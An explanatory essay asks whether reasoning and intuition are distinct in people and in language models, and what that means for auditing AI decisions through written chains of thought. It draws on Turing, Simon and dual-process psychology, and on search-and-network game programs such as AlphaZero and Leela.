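# Reasoning and intuition in machines: whether they are distinct, and what follows for explaining and auditing AI decisions

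## What reasoning and intuition mean, in people and in language models

Reasoning and intuition are two ways of reaching a judgement. A person who reasons goes through intermediate steps, each of which they could state and someone else could check, while a person who judges by intuition reaches the answer without such steps. Philosophers, mathematicians and psychologists have long argued about how the two are related in people. The same question now arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they give reasons for their answers.

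Suppose a hospital gives a language model the notes of a patient with a fever, a stiff neck and pain in bright light. The model replies that bacterial meningitis is the most likely cause and explains how each of the three findings bears on the diagnosis. It may have reached the diagnosis through the reasoning it gives, or "meningitis" may already have been the near-certain output once it had processed the notes, and the explanation may just be text that tends to accompany such a diagnosis. Even if the reasons appear before the conclusion, their order does not show which happened, because the conclusion can be fixed before the model writes any of them.

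A doctor's explanation of a diagnosis may also not reflect how the doctor reached it. In *Two Systems in the Mind*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2012) gives physicians who diagnose a disease at a glance as an example of intuitive expertise, because the answer seems to come to them by itself. Such people can usually defend their judgement when asked, but Bas and Dörfler (2024) point out in *Can AI have intuition?* that there is no evidence that the defence has anything to do with how they arrived at the judgement.

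This matters to anyone who has to rely on the diagnosis, because a reviewer who checks the listed findings has checked the decision only if those findings produced it. Otherwise, the reviewer has checked only a written explanation, and something else caused the decision.

### Turing's two faculties

In his 1938 thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Alan Turing described mathematical reasoning as a combination of two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition produces "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning", which are often right and sometimes wrong. His example is the judgement that every positive whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. Most people who have done some arithmetic simply see that this is true, and a detailed proof leads to the same result. Turing noted that the proof also contains intuitive judgements, but they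 are less open to criticism than the original one. Ingenuity is the skill of arranging propositions, figures or drawings so that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain.

Turing saw a proof as a series of small intuitions written out for others to inspect, so he did not treat intuition and reasoning as opposites.

A formal logic takes this further by writing down rules of inference that are always intuitively valid. The mathematician then needs ingenuity only to choose which permitted step to take next. *Gödel and Turing on Mathematical Intuition* (Beccuti, 2024) describes much of mathematics since Euclid as an effort to rely on intuition as little as possible. Some mathematicians had hoped that a finite list of rules could replace every intuitive judgement. Kurt Gödel ended that hope in 1931, when he proved that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable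 proofs and enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about whole numbers.

In response, Turing examined how much intuition he could remove if he allowed himself unlimited ingenuity. A machine can list the theorems of a formal system one by one, and will eventually reach any statement the system can prove. In this way, he wrote, "ingenuity is replaced by patience". Some intuition still remains, and Turing wanted a logic that admits it to show clearly which steps are intuitive and which are purely formal, and to put as little strain on the intuition as possible. Above all, it had to be beyond reasonable doubt that the results are correct whenever the intuitive steps are correct.

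The "ordinal logics" in Turing's thesis separate intuitive steps from mechanical ones, as he wanted. The intuitive step is recognising that a certain formula represents an ordinal, roughly a position in a counting sequence that continues past the finite numbers. Every other step rewrites formulas by fixed rules. A reader of such a proof therefore knows exactly which steps to take on trust. There is no guarantee that a diagnosis or a language model's text will show which of its steps are intuitive.

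### Intuition as recognition

Turing declined to explain intuition any further. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, thought it had a fairly simple explanation. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon (1992) imagines a gifted cook whose friends ask how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers at once and says that she has no systematic rules and uses her intuition, which comes from experience. Simon largely accepts this, and explains that the situation provides a cue, the cue gives her access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he writes. We recognise a friend in the same way, without being able to say which features of the face we relied on or to describe them well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out.

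Simon also explains how to build this with *productions*, which are rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". A program can consist entirely of such rules. In his simplified example of a doctor, symptoms satisfy the condition of one production, which brings up a diagnosis or a call for more tests. The diagnosis then satisfies the condition of another, which brings up the prognosis and suitable treatments. He compares the whole system to an indexed encyclopedia. The same expert may also search, which means looking ahead through possible actions and their consequences. A chess master searches a great deal in a tournament, but finds nearly every move by recognition when playing many weaker opponents at once. Simon reports that the master's play is then only a little weaker.

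In this model of intuition, the doctor is not aware of any steps leading to the diagnosis, even though it comes from a production rule that the programmer wrote and anyone can read.

### The dual-process account

Dual-process theory is the view in psychology that human thought comes in two kinds, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Kahneman illustrates it with two arithmetic problems. The answer to 2 + 2 comes to mind automatically, but to work out 17 × 24 you have to recall a procedure learnt at school and carry it out while holding the partial products in mind. The effort is measurable, since the pupils widen and the heart beats faster, and few people could finish the calculation while turning left into traffic. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, treats effort as the most useful sign of which kind of thinking is at work, because effortful tasks interfere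 with each other and effortless ones hardly do.

People can accept a quick, intuitive answer without checking it through slower reasoning. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the price of the bat is $1 higher than that of the ball. When people have to work out the price of the ball, nearly all of them think of 10 cents first, but the right answer is 5 cents. Kahneman reports that when his colleague Shane Frederick gave students this puzzle, 47 of 93 at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong.

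Theorists have described the two kinds differently. Steven Sloman's *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996) distinguishes an associative system, which relies on similarity and on which things tend to occur together, from a rule-based system, which works on symbols with logical content. The two can produce different answers to the same problem at the same time. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) instead describe a sequence in which a fast process, Type 1, produces a default answer and a slower one, Type 2, may then intervene. Many writers use the terms System 1 and System 2. Kahneman keeps these terms for convenience but concedes that the systems are "fictitious characters" with no distinct locations in the brain.

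Researchers have attributed a long list of paired properties to the two types. Evans and Stanovich distinguish the few properties that define the types from the many that often accompany them.

| Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (reflective) | Role in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Does not require working memory | Requires working memory | Defining |
| Autonomous | Cognitive decoupling, mental simulation | Defining |
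| Fast | Slow | Typical correlate |
| High capacity | Limited capacity | Typical correlate |
| Parallel | Serial | Typical correlate |
| Nonconscious | Conscious | Typical correlate |
| Biased responses | Normative (correct) responses | Typical correlate |
| Contextualised | Abstract | Typical correlate |
| Automatic | Controlled | Typical correlate |
| Associative | Rule-based | Typical correlate |
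| Decides from experience | Decides by weighing consequences | Typical correlate |
| Independent of cognitive ability | Correlated with cognitive ability | Typical correlate |

Working memory is the small store that holds information while a person uses it. Cognitive decoupling means keeping a supposition, such as "suppose the ball did cost 10 cents", separate from what one believes. An autonomous process runs without the attention that these require.

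The sorting is important because the correlates do not always occur together. Evans (2008) found that authors describe the two systems in remarkably consistent terms across theories, but Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to conclude that any process with one property typical of one system has the rest. A fast process need not be Type 1, an intuitive answer need not be biased, and a rule can be concrete and tied to its context. Some critics, such as Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, go further and hold that a single rule-based process accounts for both kinds of judgement.

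Little in the table applies directly to a machine beyond whether a judgement is reached through intermediate steps. Programs don't have pupils, for example, so pupil dilation can't be measured in them. If we defined a program's intuition by the absence of consciousness, as Turing did for mathematicians, we couldn't answer any question about it until we knew whether the program was conscious. In a sense that fits both people and programs, intuition is reaching a judgement without explicit intermediate steps that could be stated, while reasoning is reaching it through intermediate steps that could each be stated and checked. These definitions leave speed, accuracy and effort to be investigated separately.

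### How a language model produces text

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer combines information from different places in the text, so that the numbers for "stiff" can come to reflect the word "neck" in the previous sentence. It then transforms each list and passes it to the next layer. The numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*, which change with the input. The model computes them using another set of numbers, its *weights*, which stay the same from one input to the next.

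After its last layer, the network produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is exp(z(i)) divided by the sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens j. The program picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. One run of the network from input to output is called a *forward pass*. The program makes another forward pass over the lengthened text to write the next token, and repeats this until the reply ends, so a diagnosis of two hundred tokens takes two hundred passes through the same network.

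Training sets a language model's weights, which are billions of numbers, without anyone writing in rules about subjects such as meningitis. It first adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. Further rounds of training then reward useful answers.

If a user asks a model for Kahneman's 17 × 24 and allows only the answer, the network has to get to 408 in the one or two passes it takes to write the number. If the model can write more, it can first work out that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408. These written intermediate steps are called a *chain of thought*. A reader can check the claim in each line, and each line becomes part of the input to every later pass. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. This training is mostly reinforcement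 learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the kinds of output that earned a reward are made more likely.

The model uses the same weights and procedure to produce the written steps, which look like reasoning, and the bare answer, which looks like intuition. It generates every token in both with a forward pass.

### Three ways to deny the division

A machine built like this may have no separation of the human kind, and people have made that claim in incompatible ways.

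Bas and Dörfler hold that everything a machine does is logic, and they conclude that AI cannot, at present, have intuition. They compare AI with six features of intuition on which, they say, scholars agree. Intuition is rapid because it skips the steps, whereas a computer carries them out quickly. It is "alogical" in that it reaches a solution without following or breaking the rules of logic, while a machine has to represent every step of an inference and connect it to the next. It is also tacit, so nobody understands how it reaches the solution. A neural network may look equally opaque, but they attribute this to the number of variables and connections, which somebody could trace in principle. Intuition takes in the whole picture, while AI adds up details. Intuition also brings a feeling of certainty, which they deny to a system that cannot doubt. Finally, it comes spontaneously, while a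 program needs a command to start.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, instead liken language models to human intuition. They begin with a remark they attribute to Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel lecture, that AI is better at modelling human intuition than human reasoning. In their account, a language model learns from massive amounts of data to recognise and continue patterns. It does well in familiar territory and gives fluent answers whose origin is hard to see, but it lacks a mechanism for correcting itself or grasping causes. They contrast this with conventional programming, where the rules are explicit and open to audit, and conclude that human reason has to govern the machine's intuition. They use "System 1" as a metaphor and do not mean to attribute a psychology to language models.

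These claims mostly describe the same machine at different levels, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. In the example of the patient with the stiff neck, the model produces the word "meningitis" through a very long series of multiplications and additions, which an engineer with the weights and enough time could write out and check. If those count as steps that could be stated and checked, then the model reasoned, and it would have reasoned just as much if it had given a wrong diagnosis in a single token. But none of those steps is about a patient. One of them might multiply 0.031 by −1.2. At the level of judgements about the world, the model turned the notes into a diagnosis, and the forward pass need not contain any step such as "a stiff neck suggests inflammation around the brain". Described at that level, the same event fits the definition of intuition.

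Simon thought this sort of double description was ordinary. Mendel's genetics worked for decades before anyone knew what genes are made of, and it still works without reference to quarks, although genes are ultimately made of them. He also thought that whether a system is serial or parallel depends on the level at which it is described. Brain tissue works in parallel, while conscious attention handles roughly one thing at a time. Similarly, the circuits of an ordinary computer look as parallel as a neural network, but the program running on them goes step by step.

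Choosing a level does not resolve all of the disagreement. Bas and Dörfler believe that human intuition really does skip the steps, whereas Simon considers recognition an ordinary process that the person has no access to. Choosing a level also cannot settle whether a language model can correct itself, because that is a question about its behaviour.

Whether a language model is classed as System 1 or System 2 also depends on how much of its output one considers. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write token by token and can produce a chain of thought. He reserves "System 1" for models that turn an input into a decision in one forward pass or a few. Rosenbacke and colleagues give language models the opposite label because they consider the prediction of each next word,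 while Roitman considers the whole sequence of predictions.

The last way to deny the division is to say that a machine does some of both, with no boundary between them. Simon comes closest to this view, though he was writing about human experts and rule-based programs, long before today's language models. He saw "no incompatibility between intuition and analysis". Recognizing cues is the core of his expert systems, and search is an added capability that works together with it. A chess master moves between the two depending on the time available. Kahneman distinguishes two systems, but he similarly describes how easily thoughts come to mind as "a continuum, not a dichotomy", and says that practice gradually moves a skill from the effortful end to the effortless one.

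This version is only about judgements, so moving to another level of description does not refute it. For the hospital's model, it would mean that the notes made meningitis likely straight away, that writing out the findings made it somewhat more likely or ruled out a competing diagnosis, and that there was no definite point where recognition stopped and reasoning began.

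## What it would take for the two to be distinct

Reasoning and intuition could be distinct in at least five senses, and each needs its own test. For instance, they could run in different parts of a system, or they could share every part and still lead to different mistakes.

| Sense | Reasoning and intuition are separate if | Test |
|---|---|---|
| By part | different components carry them out | Disable one component: does one ability go while the other stays? |
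| By behaviour | they differ in speed, in errors or in what disrupts them | Add time pressure or a distraction: does it harm one kind of answer and spare the other? |
| By serial depth | reasoning needs more computing steps that must happen one after another | Limit the number of successive steps: does the system lose only the problems that need reasoning? |
| By internal route | the system gets from question to answer by a different computation | Trace the computation: does it pass through intermediate results in one case and not in the other? |
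| By causal role | the steps of reasoning help to produce the decision | Change a step: does the decision change? |

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the hospital installs two programs, one that reads the patient's notes and outputs a diagnosis, and another that reads the diagnosis and writes a justification for it. The diagnosis and the justification come from separate parts, but the justification has no causal role, because the first program has already finished. When a single language model works out 17 × 24, the same network writes every token, but the written steps may still have a causal role. If somebody changes the written partial product from 340 to 350 and the model's answer goes from 408 to 418, the written steps helped to produce the answer.

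The tests also call for different kinds of evidence. In *Two of What?*, Gawronski, Sherman and Trope (2014) distinguish research at the computational level, which identifies the outputs that given inputs produce and the conditions under which they do so, from research at the algorithmic level, which examines how inputs become outputs. The test by behaviour belongs to the computational level, and the tests by serial depth and internal route belong to the algorithmic level. Psychologists have relied mostly on behaviour, which is one reason they still disagree about whether people have two kinds of thinking.

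### The dispute about people

Much of the case for two kinds of thinking comes from tasks in which logic and belief can conflict. Evans and Stanovich describe three experiments from 1983 in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion does not follow, but it is believable, and people accepted it 71% of the time. They accepted an equally invalid argument, whose conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich, only 10% of the time. They accepted valid arguments 89% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 56% of the time when it was not.

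Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, who think a single process is enough, read such results as a conflict between two rules. Evans and Stanovich accept that a conflict alone shows only that two things influence the answer. They put more weight on what happens when people have to hurry or keep something else in memory at the same time. Belief then influences the answers more, and logic less. If hurrying only made the task harder, people would guess more often and both influences would weaken. Brain imaging also provides some evidence that separate parts of the brain are involved, since areas of the right prefrontal cortex associated with executive control become active when people give the logical answer against their beliefs.

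The critics' best-known objection concerns the long list of paired properties, such as fast and slow or unconscious and conscious. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, question whether two-system theories are coherent and whether the evidence supports them. According to Evans and Stanovich, their main argument is that the properties do not always occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, go further, arguing that nobody has ever shown four of the properties (consciousness, efficiency, intentionality and controllability) to correlate, and that there are good reasons to think they don't.

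Their example, quoted in the forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, is the bat-and-ball puzzle. People cannot help thinking of 10 cents first, and no experiment has made them start with another answer. In that respect the process is automatic. But people think of 10 cents only if they mean to solve the puzzle, so the process is also intentional, which is supposed to be a mark of the other type.

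Evans and Stanovich reply that they define Type 2 by working memory and cognitive decoupling, and that most of the list is not part of the definition. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer had calculated that six properties with two possible values each allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, of which a dual-process theory should permit only two. Evans and Stanovich doubt that any theory in psychology could meet that standard, and say that one property is enough if it is necessary and sufficient. They count every process outside their definition of Type 2 as Type 1. Type 1 therefore includes processes as different as emotional regulation, implicit learning and well-practised habits, so on this account no single part of the mind produces intuitions.

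Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, make the same reply to Melnikoff and Bargh in their 2018 letter, *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*. Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a defining feature that correlates with nothing predicts nothing, so it cannot be a theory. They also quote papers in which several of the letter's five signatories describe Type 1 thinking as fast and undemanding.

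This answer works better against the letter than against the 2013 theory, which makes predictions. One concerns a puzzle with four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Only about 10% of people make the right choice, A and 7. The theory predicts that people with higher cognitive ability will do better on this abstract version, and that their advantage will shrink on a realistic version that makes the right answer easy to see. Evans and Stanovich report that both happen. But such predictions link working memory to success under certain conditions, so the theory still depends on some properties occurring together.

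Another objection is that the two types may differ only in degree. Evans and Stanovich answer that people can deliberate more or less carefully, but that this variation occurs within Type 2 and does not make the difference between Type 1 and Type 2 a matter of degree. In *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021), Wim De Neys, who had signed the 2018 letter, argues that there is no good evidence for choosing between the single-process and dual-process views, and that the answer would be of no use to psychologists anyway. Dewey explains why in *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*. If the types differ in how much attention controls them, they lie at two ends of a scale, and no amount of data can establish how far apart two points must be before they differ in kind. Knowing whether the types differ in kind also would not help anyone predict how intuition and deliberation interact.

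Both views also face the problem that a correct answer to a hard question may not show that anyone deliberated, because intuition may be able to produce it too. In one task, people win a prize if they draw a red marble, either from a tray of 10 with one red marble or from a tray of 100 with nine. Many choose the larger tray, although the chance of winning is 9% there and 10% with the smaller one. The traditional explanation is that intuition counts the red marbles and only deliberation considers the ratio. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews the evidence on logical, moral and cooperative choices and finds no solid ground for assuming that intuition cannot produce one kind of answer. He cites an analysis of cooperation experiments in which limiting deliberation increased cooperative choices by only 3.1% on average.

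Some respondents to De Neys want to drop the distinction. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023) write that it is so hard to find out how the two systems work because "the systems do not exist". Dunn (2023) would treat reasoning as ordinary decision-making that weighs several cues.

Dewey prefers to keep the dispute but ask whether thought runs one or two types of algorithm. Perhaps a conflict between possible answers triggers an all-or-nothing release of extra mental resources. Type 1 algorithms would then be those that run before the release, and Type 2 algorithms those that run after it. If the resources increase gradually, no such event separates the two types. Even if the release is sudden, the algorithms before and after it would also have to differ in interesting ways. Dewey suspects that behavioural experiments may be unable to detect this separation by internal route, and that researchers may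 have to look inside the brain. Looking inside a language model is much easier, because anyone with the weights can record every activation.

### Intuitions about reasons

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning is itself a kind of intuition, namely intuition about reasons. Most of this dispute assumes instead that reasoning, if it exists as a separate process, is something other than intuition. When a doctor considers whether a stiff neck is a reason to suspect meningitis, it strikes her as a good one, usually without her going through another argument to establish that. In Mercier and Sperber's view, to reason at length is to have a series of these intuitions and put them into words.

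Mercier and Sperber think that people produce reasons mainly to justify themselves and to persuade others. According to Carter's summary of their claim in *Intuition in the Age of AI*, reasoning evolved to let people share their intuitions, so that a community could test and refine them. This would explain why people produce reasons so readily after making up their minds.

Their view still leaves a difference between reasoning and intuition. The doctor's first intuition is about what is wrong with the patient. The later ones are about whether one claim supports another, which a colleague can check without ever having seen the patient.

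### A rule cannot apply itself

Lewis Carroll had reached a related conclusion through logic alone. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue he published in 1895, the two characters discuss an argument based on Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

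The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks him to grant a further claim, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it down with the others, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles therefore needs D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The same thing happens with D and every premise after it, and Achilles is still writing when the narrator comes back some months later.

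The usual diagnosis is that Achilles keeps adding premises when he needs the Tortoise to use a rule. The rule *modus ponens* permits anyone who has "P" and "if P then Q" to write down "Q". Achilles can write this rule as a sentence, "if P is true, and if P then Q, then Q is true", and add it to the premises, but the new sentence yields nothing further until somebody applies modus ponens to it. For the same reason, a formal system with axioms and no rules of inference proves nothing beyond its axioms. Simon's production rules also need a mechanism that matches their conditions and carries out their actions.

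Every piece of reasoning therefore contains steps that the reasoner takes without further reasoning. Turing allowed for this in his picture of a proof, in which small intuitions replace a large one. In a language model, the step from "340 + 68" to "408" happens inside the network. Asking the model to add the units, tens and hundreds separately would make each step smaller, but the model would still need a forward pass to write each token.

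Reasoning differs from intuition in that a reader can check its steps. If a model answers a multiplication problem with only 408, a reader who doubts the answer has to redo the whole calculation. If the model also writes out the two partial products, the reader can check three simpler claims, the two products and their sum, and see which is wrong. The order of the steps also matters, because the sum uses both products and a mistake in either one carries over.

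The longer route offers a way to find errors, but this does not make it more accurate. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, an argument of a hundred steps is free of error only about 37% of the time. Carroll's regress is also about whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so it has no bearing on whether anyone reached the conclusion by going through them.

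### From shared weights to worthless explanations

Someone who thinks that a language model has no boundary between reasoning and intuition might conclude that its written reasons are worthless. The argument could go like this:

1. Reasons explain a decision only if they helped to produce it.
2. In people, a separate process of deliberation secures this.
3. In a network, the same weights produce quick answers and written steps.
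4. So a network has no separate reasoning.
5. So its written steps neither explain its decisions nor support an audit.

The first premise is plausible. If the model got its diagnosis of meningitis from a phrase in the referral letter, the three findings may still be excellent grounds for the diagnosis, but a reviewer can't use them to predict what the model would do with a patient who had the same symptoms and a different letter.

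The second premise makes two claims, and both are doubtful. Psychologists dispute whether people have a separate process of deliberation at all. Even if they do, that doesn't guarantee that the reasons people give are the ones that moved them. In Evans and Stanovich's account, deliberation only sometimes intervenes, and people who choose cards because the rule mentions them then defend their choice by logic. If an explanation needed such a guarantee, many human explanations would fail too. One could accept that result, but then the argument would give no reason to trust people's explanations more than a machine's.

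The third premise is true of an ordinary language model, but the fourth step does not follow from it, because one processor can run two procedures. A computer can find 17 × 24 by looking it up in a stored table or by adding partial products. Both procedures use the same circuits, but they take different numbers of steps and go wrong in different ways. A language model's weights stay fixed while its input and activations change, so the same weights could also carry out more than one procedure, though only experiments can show whether they do.

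Evans and Stanovich say that, by their definition, two types of process imply distinct cognitive and neurological systems. Someone could defend the fourth step by applying this standard to machines and arguing that a single network has no separate reasoning because it has no separate part for it. But different regions of one network might do the two jobs. More importantly, this defence makes the fourth step a claim about parts, whereas the fifth step depends on a claim about causes.

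That is why the fifth step fails. In the hospital with two programs, a separate part writes the reasons, which have no effect on the diagnosis. A single language model writes both the reasons and the answer, and what it writes can affect its answer. The hospital's language model may have favoured influenza until it wrote down the stiff neck.

Researchers test the causal role of written reasoning directly by changing a written step and seeing what happens to the decision. The result is easiest to interpret when the decision changes. If the model's answer is still 408 after someone changes 340 to 350, the model may not have used the written steps, or it may have processed them and corrected the error.

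The result for one decision may not hold for another, even in the same model. A model that cannot multiply two large numbers in a single pass has to rely on the steps it writes, but it may recognise a textbook case of meningitis immediately and add the reasons afterwards. Its written steps would then explain the multiplication but not the diagnosis.

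## Programs with one part that guesses and another that searches or proves

Some game-playing programs were designed with separate parts for guessing and searching. AlphaGo Zero, which beat an earlier champion program by 100 games to 0 (DeepMind, 2017), consists of a neural network and a search procedure. In one forward pass, the network turns a Go position into a probability for each possible move and a *value*, an estimate of who will win. The search procedure plays out moves and replies from the current position and runs the network on the positions it reaches. AlphaZero uses the same design for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

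*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a similar program for the board game Hex, and compares its network to System 1 and its search to System 2. In such a program, separate parts do the guessing and the searching, and anyone running it can easily test this separation by switching the search off.

### How the search overrules the network

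The search builds a tree of possible continuations by running *simulations*, 1,600 for each move in AlphaGo Zero's training games. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds that position, runs the network on it once, and uses the resulting value to update the average value of each move that led there.

At each position, the simulation follows the move with the highest score. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) give the formula in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*:

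score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions reached through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability the network gave the move, n is the number of times the search has followed it, and N is the sum of n over all moves from that position. The constant c controls how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high P, and a move's bonus shrinks as the search follows it more often. When the simulations are over, the program in match play makes the move the search followed most often.

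Suppose a chess player has two sensible moves, A, which captures a pawn, and B, which defends. The network gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%. Let c be 1, and let an untried move have an average value of 0. The first simulation follows A because it has the higher probability, and the network gives the resulting position a value of +0.4. The second adds a reply by the opponent, and the value is +0.1. The third tries another reply, which captures the player's queen, and the value is −0.8. The average for A is now −0.1, so the search switches to B, where every position it reaches has a value of +0.4.

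| Visits so far | Score of A | Score of B | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1, B 0 | 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 | 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 | A |
| A 2, B 0 | 0.25 + 0.38 = 0.63 | 0 + 0.28 = 0.28 | A |
| A 3, B 0 | −0.10 + 0.35 = 0.25 | 0 + 0.35 = 0.35 | B |
| A 3, B 1 | −0.10 + 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 | B |
| A 3, B 6 | −0.10 + 0.60 = 0.50 | 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.49 | A |

After nine simulations, B has six visits and A has three. If the search stopped here, the program would play B, although the network had favoured A by four to one. If it continued, the bonus would send the next simulation back to A, in case the bad result was misleading.

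A reviewer with access to this tree can see the reply that made A look bad. But the tree doesn't show why losing the queen is worth −0.8, because that number came from the network. The only knowledge of the game built into the search procedure is the rules, including how to score a finished game. AlphaZero uses the same procedure for all three games, but the network has to learn each game separately. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the search may average many evaluations that share the same mistake.

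### What each part can do alone

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without its search, so that it played the move it gave the highest probability. Its Elo rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 with search. A lead of 200 points on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games. The network alone was almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search, beat the European champion and had a rating of 3,144.

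*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compares two chess programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which is modelled on it, with and without search. The ratings below come from the paper's own tournament and are not comparable with the Go ratings. The percentages are the share of 10,000 chess puzzles that each version solved.

| Version | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
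|---|---|---|
| Move probabilities only | 1,777 (56.1%) | 2,292 (88.6%) |
| Values only | 1,992 (82.0%) | 2,418 (95.9%) |
| Both, with 400 simulations per move | 2,470 (95.6%) | 2,858 (99.6%) |

Anthony and colleagues began their Hex experiments with a tree search that had no network and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. They then trained a network to imitate the search's choices. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learnt from, so the two were about equally strong. When the network guided the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the original search. Doubling the original search's simulations instead produced a win rate of only 56%.

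In Hex, each part can play without the other, but the two together are much stronger than either. The network mostly helps by directing the search to the moves worth examining. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish, a conventional chess program, examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games.

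### How a search becomes a guess

The separation is less clean once we consider where the network's guesses come from. AlphaGo Zero learns by playing against itself. For each position in these games, the program stores the proportion of visits that the search gave to each move, and later adds who won. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

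Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. For each move a, π(a) is its share of the search's visits and p(a) is the probability the network gave it. In the chess example, the search turned the network's 80% and 20% into visit shares of 33% and 67%. The middle term is about 1.15 with the network's original probabilities, and falls to its minimum of about 0.64 if the network learns to output 33% and 67%. The next search from that position then favours B from the start and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

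Anthony and colleagues call this procedure *expert iteration*. The expert is a slow search that finds good moves, and the apprentice is a fast network trained to imitate them. The improved network then guides the search, and the cycle repeats. They compare this to how people improve their intuitions by studying a game, much as Kahneman describes skills becoming effortless with practice. Developers can similarly train a language model to answer in one pass where it previously needed a chain of written steps.

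Whether a move came from searching or guessing therefore depends partly on when one looks. A trained network may favour move B immediately because an earlier search found that move A loses the queen. But the network outputs only a probability, and a reviewer can no longer inspect the line of play that justified it.

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a neural network could reproduce the results of search without searching. They used Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, to evaluate 15.3 billion moves in positions from human games, and trained a network to predict the evaluations. The largest version solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had occurred in its training data. It also reached grandmaster level in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It did not fully match Stockfish, which solved 99.8% of the puzzles with the settings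 that had produced the training data.

This network plays without explicit search, but it makes a separate forward pass for each legal move, typically around thirty in all. The program then picks the move with the best prediction. It therefore compares alternatives explicitly but never plays out the opponent's replies.

### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that plays this well may have learnt a huge number of rules of thumb, or it may work out future moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of future moves inside Leela's network with the search switched off. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. Each has one winning line, which begins with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. The network only has to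 output the first of these moves, so the study tested whether it also represents the third.

Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. For every puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board on which the original solution was no longer best. They ran the network on both boards and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original one. Doing this in the tenth layer to the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, averaged 0.55.

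Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to read the third move's landing square from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. The probe shows that the information is present, and the copying experiment shows that the network uses it. They did not establish exactly how the network looks ahead. They also chose difficult positions, so the network may rely on simpler cues in other positions.

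They had also followed only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the same network evaluates alternative lines. When he disturbed the squares involved in one of two good lines, the network often switched to the other. He also found weak traces of moves up to the seventh ahead, counting both players' moves, but the results varied greatly with the kind of position.

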